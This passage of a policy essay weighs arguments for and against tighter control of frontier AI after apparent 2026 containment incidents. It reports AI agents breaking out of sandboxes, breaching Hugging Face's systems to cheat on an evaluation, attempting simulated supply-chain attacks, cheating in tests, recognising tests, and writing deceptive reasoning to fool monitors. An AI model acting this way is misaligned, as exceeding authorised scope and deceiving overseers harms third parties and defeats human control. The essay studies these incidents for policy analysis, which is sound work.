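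In OpenAI's own testing, the same two models ranked in the opposite order. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of whether models exceed their intended scope on difficult or impossible tasks. Without production safeguards, Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. OpenAI also reports that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office work. The security company Socket objected, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the independent findings that undercut this account.

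A third comparison is a study of cheating that AISI published in July, a week before its own incident came to light. The study counted as cheating any step towards the goal that broke the rules or fell outside the task's scope. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Afterwards the models often did not admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Asking a model why it did something is therefore a poor way to choose between the four explanations.

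| Test | What counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, cheating study | Attempting an out-of-scope or prohibited action | 12.6% | Mythos Preview 7.8% |
| AISI, July incident | Unsanctioned action on the real internet | 3% | Mythos 5 21% |
| OpenAI, test built after the breach | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | Astra 0% |
| AISI, September simulation | Completing a simulated supply-chain attack | 6.3% | Astra 29.2% |

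Sol's rate varies from 3% to 48% because the tests measured different things in different situations. Astra's 0% is good evidence about situations like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach, but the result did not hold in AISI's scenario. None of these figures measures a general disposition on its own, and a rule that restricts any model above a certain rate would have to specify which test is used to measure it.

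### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine such evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of it if the hypothesis is false)

The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The hypothesis is that a model has a general disposition to disregard limits.

1. Before the test, the odds are 1 to 9, a probability of 10%.
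2. The model breaks out of a faulty test environment. Suppose this is three times likelier if it has the disposition. The odds become 3 to 9, or 25%.
3. The testers repair the environment and run the test again, and the model breaks out again. Suppose this is ten times likelier if it has the disposition. The odds become 30 to 9, or about 77%.

The second breakout is stronger evidence than the first because the repair has removed an innocent explanation. A clean second test would be weaker evidence than a second breakout. Suppose the chance of a second breakout was 50% with the disposition and 5% without it, which gives the same ratio of ten. The chances of a clean result are then 50% and 95%, so a clean result lowers the probability of the disposition only from 25% to about 15%.

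The conclusion depends heavily on the starting odds. Someone who began at 1 to 99 would reach only 23% after both breakouts, while someone who began at even odds would reach 97%. Two reasonable people can therefore accept every fact about an incident and still disagree about what it shows. Multiplying the odds by three for every run in the same faulty environment would also be a mistake, because ten runs that share one mistake in the instructions are closer to one observation than to ten.

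### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make the model look more or less dangerous than it is. A model that believes it is in a simulation may attack a target it would leave alone in reality. A model may also behave well because it recognises the test, and act differently in ordinary use.

AISI names awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its September results. Based on the transcripts and earlier incidents, it still thinks Astra could possibly attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation. Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. In April, AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to conceal where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

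Anthropic's incidents are a small sample of how models act after deciding that their surroundings are real. In five of the six runs found in July, the model reached that conclusion at some point. It stopped in one and continued in the other four. A belief that they were in a simulation cannot fully excuse the models in those four runs, although they may have gone back and forth about what was real.

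A clean result is also less reassuring if the model can recognise that it is being tested. In the worked example, if a model with the disposition usually recognised the repaired test and behaved well, its chance of a second breakout might fall from 50% to 10%. A clean result would then lower the probability that the model has the disposition from 25% only to 24%, so the investigators would learn almost nothing from the repeat test. Reading the model's reasoning helps only when the model writes down that it suspects a test. OpenAI says in its safety overview for Astra that its results show the importance of developing audit methods that go beyond this written reasoning.

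### Why more testing finds more incidents

The number of incidents a developer finds depends partly on how hard it looks. Anthropic began looking for incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure. In its widest search, Anthropic scanned the transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged.

A developer with less testing, or fewer saved records, could have the same problem and find nothing. In its July review, Anthropic found about one bad run in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that reviewed 10,000 similar runs would have about a 65% chance of finding none. Ranking the two developers by incident count would make the less careful one look safer, and penalising every reported incident would give developers a reason to search less.

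Even a large search finds only what its designers thought to look for. AISI considers past incidents a valuable guide to testing new models, but it says how to spot failures that no earlier model has shown is an "urgent and open technical question". A developer that reports no incidents should therefore publish how many runs it searched, what it searched for and how many of those runs gave the model a chance to reach real systems.

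## Reasons for tighter control

Test results rarely establish how a model will behave later, but someone still has to decide what it may do in the meantime. Advocates of tighter control make five main arguments for acting before the evidence is complete. Each assumes that harm would arise in a different way, so they support different restrictions.

### Loss of control

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel consists of 40 experts, and the UN General Assembly established it. The argument runs as follows:

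1. Containment failures show models pursuing goals that their developers did not give them.
2. The cause lies in how developers train models, so greater capability will not remove it and may make it worse.
3. A more capable model could do harm that nobody can undo.
4. Developers should therefore accept restrictions while the failures are still small.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, says the risk combines three conditions: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He says all three were present in the Hugging Face breach.

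The second premise matters most. The panel's September brief, which Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes at length, distinguishes misalignment from ordinary error. Greater competence reduces errors caused by a lack of knowledge, but it makes a system with the wrong goal better at reaching that goal. The brief classifies the breach as misalignment because the agents set out to cheat on the evaluation, a goal nobody had assigned them.

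Bengio had described much of the danger beforehand. At a February session on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, he pointed to agents that run for long periods, have access to credentials and the internet, and interact with one another, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). All of these featured in the breach five months later. This confirms his view of the conditions for failure, but not the claim that more capable models will fail worse.

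On the third premise, the panel's preliminary report in July describes a problem of timing. Policymakers need scientific evidence, but it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, according to beSpacific's summary in *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Hindustan Times summit in November that the agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure, and that something similar could easily happen in financial markets. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. This figure is his personal judgement and is not derived from the incidents.

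Sceptics say the incidents fall well short of supporting such a claim. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) says the word "rogue" unhelpfully treats AI agents like people and obscures more important issues. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the panel agrees on the default interpretation that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. If so, better security might be enough.

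Supporters of tighter control reply that their argument does not require AI systems to have a rebellious motive. An agent that pursues only a high score can do great damage if nobody can stop it, and the panel doubts that today's safeguards will work once agents can understand and plan around them. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable.

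Testers could check the second premise by putting successive models through the same containment test. So far the results conflict, since GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor in OpenAI's test and worse in AISI's. The premise is plausible but unproven. It supports a restriction that a developer can get lifted by showing improvement more than it supports a permanent one.

### Misuse

A model that breaks into a company without being told to could also do so for a criminal. If some people with access will ask for this, and safeguards will not stop all of them, access should depend on what the model can do. In this account, the danger comes from the model obeying people who misuse it. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies have warned that time is running out to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure.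 The UN panel's preliminary report also lists fraud and biological threats among the possible uses, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*.

The objection that a containment failure adds little to what testers already know about misuse is largely right. In the Hugging Face case, the ExploitGym scores alone would have shown the same skill. A rule against misuse should therefore apply when a system scores high, whether or not it has broken out.

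Mock targets lack some features of real ones, such as staff who notice an intrusion. The July breach showed that agents could get into a live company's systems and that its staff could remove them. The invented identities in AISI's incident were also a kind of fraud that a criminal could tell an AI system to commit.

The misuse argument supports access controls, but it gives little reason to stop training unless someone might steal the weights. It also depends on the safeguards, so it is a much stronger argument against publishing a model's weights than against hosting a model with working classifiers.

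### Accidents in complex systems

A third argument requires neither a misaligned model nor a malicious user. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed it in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He thought complexity and tight coupling made a system prone to disaster. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, one failure quickly leads to the next, leaving little time to step in.

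Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident even if everyone does their job, so he called such accidents "normal". Extra safety devices may not help, because they add new interactions. He concluded that society should give up some technologies, including nuclear power, and restrict others.

The Hugging Face breach involved this kind of unforeseen interaction. The agents coordinated through an internal tool that nobody had designed for communication, as dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports. The UN panel found that network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response all failed at once.

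If four layers of protection each fail 10% of the time, independently, all four fail together once in 10,000 times. But if one hidden weakness can defeat all four, they fail together whenever someone finds it. A developer that wrongly assumes the layers are independent will therefore think they are far safer than they are. Perrow's theory suggests that developers should leave a margin for failures nobody has imagined and write rules in advance for when to stop, because staff often cannot tell what is happening during an accident.

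A rival school studied organisations that run hazardous operations with very few serious accidents. From the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, also at Berkeley, observed aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity companies. They credited the good safety records to backup systems, constant training, close study of near misses, leaders who put safety ahead of output, and a willingness to let junior staff act. For example, even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier's deck can halt flight operations. According to this theory of high-reliability organisations, a company that has a bad accident mainly needs to be run better.

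The breach supports the rival theory in one important respect, because it was not tightly coupled. OpenAI had its first warning more than six weeks before agents reached Hugging Face's systems, which was ample time for a well-run organisation to act. Perrow's defenders can answer that aircraft carrier crews and air traffic controllers perfected their routines on equipment that changed slowly, while AI developers test a new model every few months. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, says that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity offer proven practices, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but that these may not be enough as agents become more capable.

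Both theories support stop rules, but they differ on when testing should resume. Under high-reliability theory, testing could restart once the company had fixed its procedures and given on-call staff clear authority to stop a test. Perrow's theory would also require a simpler system, with fewer agents running at once and fewer services shared between them.

### Declining oversight

Developers catch bad behaviour partly by reading the reasoning that models write out as they work. If that reasoning becomes less complete or less honest as models improve, later tests will be less informative than today's. Advocates conclude that developers should restrict training now, or at least show that they can still monitor a model before building a more capable one.

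*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said the most advanced internal models had shown patterns of hiding their reasoning entirely, or of writing deceptive "cover story" reasoning to satisfy human monitors. They also said the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others say the companies should stop training new models entirely.

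The report does not name its sources. It gives no transcripts, test results or rates, so readers cannot tell how often the deception happened, in which models, or how researchers distinguished it from reasoning that was just short or mistaken. Two dozen people are too many to dismiss, but they may be repeating one another's accounts of the same few tests. The companies did not address the claim about concealed reasoning in their replies. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed pre-training for a recent model to allow more security work.

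OpenAI's public statements are milder. When it released Astra in September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that monitoring models' thoughts would keep getting harder. OpenAI said that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but does not think in a hidden layer, and that it had not intended the change. It disputed a report by The Information that a new training technique might have made the model's thoughts less transparent. These statements support the claim that models are writing down less of their reasoning, but they do not show that any model is writing false reasoning. METR's findings on the July breach even suggest otherwise, since the agents it studied seemed willing to leave their written reasoning unaltered.

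Developers could respond by monitoring models' actions instead of their written reasoning. Hugging Face caught the intruders that way, but only after they had broken in. Written reasoning can reveal a plan before the model acts on it.

If the argument is right, keeping a model in-house is not enough. According to Mills, people inside the companies have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A model that can deceive the people monitoring it is arguably more dangerous inside the company that develops it, where it may help to build its successor.

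### Competition between developers

A developer that accepts the other arguments may still see little point in acting alone. If it stops, it loses customers and investors to rivals, and the danger remains because the rivals carry on. A rule that binds every developer would remove that disadvantage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for legislation to slow the whole industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits.

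In a simple game with invented numbers, two developers each gain 3 if both pause and 2 if both continue. If only one continues, it gains 4 and the other gains 1. Each gains more by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and get 2 each instead of 3. In this game, they each get 3 only if an outside rule makes both pause.

The conclusion changes if developers are sufficiently afraid of a catastrophe. Suppose that risk reduces a developer's gain from continuing while the other pauses from 4 to 2.5. Each developer would then prefer to pause if it were sure the other had paused, so reliable inspection might achieve much of what a legal order would.

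Developers do sometimes slow down on their own, which counts against the strong form of the argument. According to Common Dreams, Amodei wrote on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, though that is far short of stopping. It is also unclear how much the companies want a binding rule. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI points out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft. It would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if the model posed imminent catastrophic harm.

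A national rule would also leave foreign competitors free to continue. Business Standard reports that on 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks.

### When slower adoption is better

Private companies may move too fast because they face competition and do not bear all the harm they cause. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) uses an economic model to study how fast society should adopt a promising technology that might turn out to be disastrous.

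Each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. There is some chance that the new one will cause a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. It is best for a sector to adopt the new technology only when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck

Here μ is the currently estimated probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming, and η is the chance that a sector using the technology cannot switch back. The loss is the present value of the old technology's output plus any damage beyond what the new technology produces. Each year without a disaster lowers μ, so waiting makes adoption safer.

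Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration starts μ at 20% and sets λ at 5% a year and η at one half. Damages range from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and they compare two versions of the new one. Putting their numbers into the formula gives the share of sectors that should have adopted it by each date:

| Years from the start | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
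|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

The better technology should spread more slowly after the early years, because damages grow with its capabilities. Society would lose little from a short delay, since it can enjoy the technology for a long time afterward.

Private firms adopt too soon because they count only the damage they will bear themselves. In one of the paper's examples, a firm counts only the square root of the social damage, so it treats potential damage of 4 as 2. For the slower-growing technology, this brings full adoption forward from about year 43 to about year 31.

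These dates are illustrations and should not guide anyone's timetable for AI. The case for delay also depends on several assumptions:

- **Some adoption is irreversible.** If every sector could switch back after a disaster, η would be zero and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it produced more than the old one.
- **Society learns by waiting.** In the model, people learn about the danger at the same speed however few sectors use the technology.
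- **The damage is large.** If a disaster would cost a sector less than the technology produces, gradual adoption is still best, but faster improvement becomes a reason to adopt sooner.
- **Improvement continues regardless.** The technology gets better at a fixed rate even if nobody adopts it, and no rival country gains from the delay. The result therefore supports limits on use, and does not show that slowing development is worthwhile.

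Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, disputes the assumption about learning in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025). He argues that if people discover harms only through real use, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals problems sooner. The case is stronger if they can reverse the adoption.

Neither account fully fits the 2026 incidents. In the Hugging Face breach, developers learned about the behaviour without releasing the main model, so wide adoption was not necessary. But they learned by running models, not by waiting. Delaying release while allowing tests in better sandboxes would let developers keep learning this way, whereas halting all testing would not.

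Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both through use and through the passage of time. They find that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case result for a regulator who does not know how a company learns or how far its interests differ from society's. The limit caps how much the company can scale up a technology in each period, and the cap changes as information arrives. Unlike Acemoglu and Lensman's result, this one can apply to development as well as use. The regulator could tighten the cap after a containment failure and loosen it after a convincing repair. But the result assumes that the regulator can observe the technology's scale and enforce the cap.

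### Slower development or a ban

People who accept these arguments still disagree about how strict the controls should be. Amodei wants slower development so that safety work can keep up. He thinks stopping altogether is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and it can be built safely. One of his proposals is that companies might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

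Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. They would also pause development of advanced AI until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Sanders told the Senate, according to the Associated Press, that it is "insane" to keep building a technology that many of the most knowledgeable people say we cannot control. The campaign group Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development, partly to give Congress time to write good laws, according to its director, Phil Aroneanu.

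Some researchers object to the gradual approach because it relies on tests. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody knows how to reliably predict a model's dangers. Approving models one at a time would then give companies official permission to continue dangerous work.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) divides the danger into two kinds. "State risk" builds up each month that people use a model of a given capability. "Step risk" comes from each increase in capability, however long the increase takes. Slowing development adds months of state risk and leaves step risk unchanged, so it reduces the total danger only if researchers use the extra time to make models safer. A ban on new models avoids their step risk, but the state risk of existing models remains.

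In Gan's main scenario, most of the benefit comes from safety research and very little from delay. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, lowers it to 51% without delaying any advance in capability. The best rule he tested that also slowed capability research lowered it by less than one further percentage point. These figures depend on assumptions about risk, and slowing capability research is more worthwhile under other assumptions about budgets and computing use. But they suggest that anyone who orders a slowdown should also specify what safety work the developer must do during it.

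For someone who wants slower development, a containment failure is a reason to tighten restrictions and a good record is a reason to relax them. Some people instead want a permanent ban because they think nobody can judge a superintelligent system's dangers, and they would not lift it after a clean test.

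## Reasons against tighter control

Someone can oppose tighter control without believing the 2026 incidents were harmless. Opponents think restricting a model is the wrong response, either because something else would protect the public better or because the restriction would itself do harm.

### Better security engineering

In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a manager at the security company Forescout blames the models' surroundings more than the models. OpenAI's agents exploited weaknesses to get past their isolation, and Anthropic's models used connections that configuration errors had left open. In both cases the technical controls allowed more than the instructions did. Security staff have dealt with this mismatch for decades, for instance when a firewall blocks one route but an overlooked connection leaves another open. The remedies are familiar: blocking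 network access by default, issuing credentials that expire quickly, keeping test systems apart from production systems, and rehearsing a full shutdown. Restricting one model would leave the same gaps open for the next one.

Some writers add that talking about the model's behaviour lets the company off too lightly. The columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, complains that stories about agent "civilizations" distract from the people at OpenAI who saw warning signs and did not act on them. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who focus on the model instead of management's decisions may end up making the company's defence for it.

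The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a more moderate position. They argue that AI is a "normal technology" that society can manage much as it managed earlier ones. In September 2026 they applied this idea to the incidents in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published by AI as Normal Technology. They distinguish alignment, which changes the model itself, from control, which limits from outside what the model can do. They say known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, and that further spending on control will probably do more good than further spending on alignment. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do. But they don't consider control solved, and expect it to keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest in it.

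OpenAI's experience in July is the best reason to doubt that repairs are enough, because agents found new flaws in the shared software service within days of its repair. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. A barrier around a test also protects nobody once a customer is using the model and has deliberately given it internet access.

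The engineering argument is therefore a good reason not to restrict a model once its developer has shown that new barriers work. Before then, it supports a restriction, because the obvious way to make a developer repair its sandbox is to stop the dangerous tests until it does.

### Marginal risk and resilience

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Keeping the model away from attackers can remove only this added risk. If it is small, defending the systems they target may protect more people.

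Suppose attackers using existing tools would succeed 1,000 times a year, and a new model would raise this to 1,050. A perfect restriction on the model would prevent 50 attacks, while a defensive measure that stops one attack in ten, whichever tool the attackers use, would prevent 105. But if the model would raise the total to 3,000, the restriction would prevent 2,000 attacks and the defensive measure only 300. These numbers are invented, but much of the disagreement is about which case is closer to the truth.

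Open-weight models provide evidence that the addition is small. In an independent evaluation described in Lawfare, the Chinese model Kimi 2.5 performed competitively with the frontier models of its day on structured cybersecurity tasks. However, it was not as good at discovering and exploiting flaws, the skill OpenAI's agents used to get out of their sandbox.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that a model often lacks the information to determine whether a request is harmful. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be a marketer or a fraudster, and the model can refuse the fraudster only by also refusing the marketer. The best protection against fraudulent email has come from spam filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training, which work equally well whether a person or a model wrote the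 message.

Narayanan and Kapoor call their general strategy resilience, which they define, following the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, as the capacity of a system to deal with harm. Some of the measures they recommend, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, are useful whatever AI turns out to be like. Others, such as encouraging open-weight releases, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They cautiously favour these too, and want governments to be ready to change course.

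One of their reasons is that catastrophic misalignment is what they call a speculative risk. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and more measurements settled the question. They think research may likewise show that the risk of an AI catastrophe is zero, so they consider it a poor basis for restricting people's freedom today.

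The incidents have weakened the case for relying on resilience. Marginal risk compares what human attackers can do with and without a model. When a model attacks a company that nobody asked it to attack, there may be no human attacker who would have done the same with older tools. Narayanan and Kapoor now admit they paid too little attention to risks that arise during development and testing.

Second, defences may not keep up. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that copies itself from machine to machine and uses AI to devise a different attack for each target. Defenders could stop older worms by repairing the particular flaws they relied on, but this one does not rely on a fixed list of flaws. Even so, restricting a hosted frontier model would not stop it, because it runs open-weight models on the machines it has taken over.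 Narayanan and Kapoor think it is plausible but not certain that more capable agents will shift the balance towards attackers, and they call for urgent spending on defence.

A government can both support repairs to machines and restrict a model. Repairing millions of machines takes time, and temporarily restricting a model that adds a great deal of risk could allow more time for repairs.

### Tools for defenders

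A model that can break into a system can also help the system's owner find the weak points before attackers do. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of Google, which found potential security problems more effectively after adding language models to its tools for testing open-source software. The Forescout manager argues that if access to such models becomes slow or expensive, attackers will switch to another provider or an open-weight model, while a small organisation defending itself may have no alternative.

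In July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. They argued that defenders need models about as capable as the ones attackers use. The usual example is Hugging Face's own investigation, which used an open-weight model after hosted models blocked the work. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is an ordinary tool, but agrees that defenders must not slow down while their adversaries speed up.

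Supporters of restrictions answer that a company hosting a model can see how people use it. CBS News reports that Anthropic discovered people using Claude in ways that could help develop biological weapons, then banned and reported the accounts. Anthropic could do this partly because it oversees the systems Claude runs on. If those users had run an open-weight model on their own machines, perhaps no one would have noticed.

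Developers could also remedy Hugging Face's trouble by checking who their users are, without removing the restriction. The Forescout manager proposes something similar, with verified identities, permanent logs and access that expires.

Giving attackers and defenders equal access does not guarantee equal results, because an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to find many and then get everyone to install the repairs. Defenders would gain more from a few months' head start than from a simultaneous release to everyone. A defender should also hesitate before giving a model with a record of containment failures unrestricted access to a hospital's network, since it might exceed its assignment there too.

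### Concentration of power

Narayanan and Kapoor call policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI "nonproliferation". Examples include requiring licences to build models and banning the publication of weights. They object that these policies leave society dependent on a few companies. A flaw in a widely used model would affect every product built on it, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s because so many computers ran the same software. Only researchers at those companies would have the access needed for safety work. If someone stole the weights, the public would have few other defences, because it had relied on the restriction.

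Another objection is that tighter control could concentrate power. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says people who own their AI are like free farmers, while those who can only rent it are like "corporate serfs", though its author is neutral about open-weight models and doubts they are sustainable in the long run. Sam Altman has named the concentration of power as one of the two great dangers of AI, alongside loss of control. According to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman wrote in September that the results could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used a very powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else.

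Critics also accuse the leading companies of favouring rules that would shut out their rivals. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* notes that Anthropic supports chip controls, mandatory safety tests and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a cheap model on a more expensive one's answers. All three favour companies that already have computing power. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the same newspaper in *‘Primarily a PR story’* that OpenAI has advertised the dangers of its models since GPT-2 to suggest that they are powerful and deserve investment and "privileged regulatory status".

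Revenue figures make this charge somewhat plausible. Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla, a company that supports open models, reports in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026) that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4% of the revenue. Companies that sell access to closed models would gain if some of that work moved to them. But their opponents have financial interests too. The *Hindustan Times* editorial points out that Nvidia sells more chips if many small companies build AI, and that Meta's free models undercut its competitors' paid ones.

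A company's motive for supporting a rule is weak evidence about whether the rule is needed. The charge of self-interest also fits some restrictions much better than others. Mandatory tests cost a small company a larger share of its income than they do OpenAI. But a restriction that follows a containment failure would have applied first to OpenAI and Anthropic, since their models did the best-documented damage.

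Lawmakers can exempt small companies. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the full licensing scheme in the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would cover only developers with very large revenues and AI budgets. Opponents still accused the bill of threatening open models, because a regulator could change the thresholds. Mowshowitz replies that no law can both let everyone publish any model they like and prevent a catastrophe. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* suggests giving companies antitrust protection so that they can cooperate on security. In exchange, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators had checked the risks.

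The concentration argument is strongest against a restriction that blocks a model's release but allows internal use. Only the developer's staff would then have the most capable model, which is close to what Altman says he fears.

### Competition with China

If American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, an authoritarian government may be the first to have the most powerful systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei gives this as one of his reasons for opposing a full stop. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, goes further in remarks quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, putting the American lead at six to nine months and adding that "every month counts".

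80,000 Hours, a group that has long warned about the risks of AI, gives almost the same figure but reaches a different conclusion. It says that across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. The dispute is therefore mostly about what the American lead makes possible.

If China keeps to its present pace whatever American companies do, each month of American delay shortens the American lead by a month, whether the companies stop completely or work at half speed for twice as long. If all of them waited six weeks, as Anthropic says it did before training its next model, they would lose about a fifth of a lead of six and a half months. A 90-day wait would lose them nearly half. According to *The Indian Express*, Amodei has said that an "extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the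 danger, but that is longer than the whole lead.

This assumption may be too pessimistic. 80,000 Hours argues that China could not keep up without American help, especially American chips. To the extent that Chinese companies depend on American chips or learn from American models, slowing AI development in the United States would also slow it in China. The United States can also try to widen its lead, which Amodei wants it to do through export controls. These points make a delay of some months easier to defend, but they do not show that the country could safely delay for years.

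Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead is far too short for that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

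The first reactions from the United States and China to Amodei's September essay were discouraging. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump responded that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. But Amodei notes that the White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

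Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that countries have much reason to race each other at the expense of safety. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but they did not race in nuclear power, because a country with unsafe reactors would suffer most of the damage itself. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI accidents to be mainly local too. The comparison fits a faulty AI system in a hospital better than an agent with internet access, which can cause damage in other countries.

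These arguments concern a national slowdown. Holding back one model after one bad test sets the country back much less, because the other American developers keep working. Altman, whose company would be among those held back, wrote in September that American competitive pressure should never justify recklessness.

### Testing less and disclosing less

If bad test results lead to restrictions, developers can avoid restrictions by not looking for bad results. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that searching its old test records will reveal a containment failure, which would trigger a restriction costing it $500 million. The expected cost of searching is then $100 million, so a company that cares only about money will not search unless it expects to learn something worth more than that.

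It faces a second choice if it does find something. Say there is a 10% chance that outsiders will discover a failure it has hidden. It would then face the same $500 million restriction and a fine of $2 billion. Hiding the failure costs 10% of $2.5 billion, or $250 million on average, and disclosing it costs $500 million. The company hides it. In general, hiding pays whenever

chance of discovery × (fine + cost of restriction) < cost of restriction

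These figures are invented, but disclosure has had real drawbacks for developers in 2026. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries into the Hugging Face incident by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of several states, some acting jointly and four alone. Other developers will have noticed these inquiries, but fear of the consequences does not stop every company from disclosing. Anthropic searched its records and published what it found after OpenAI's disclosure had drawn attention to the problem.

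Aviation has dealt with a similar problem. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped a crash after the same misunderstanding. United had warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally waive the penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

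The system has received well over a million reports, which is good evidence that people will disclose mistakes when it is safe. Its effect on the number of crashes is harder to measure, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same period.

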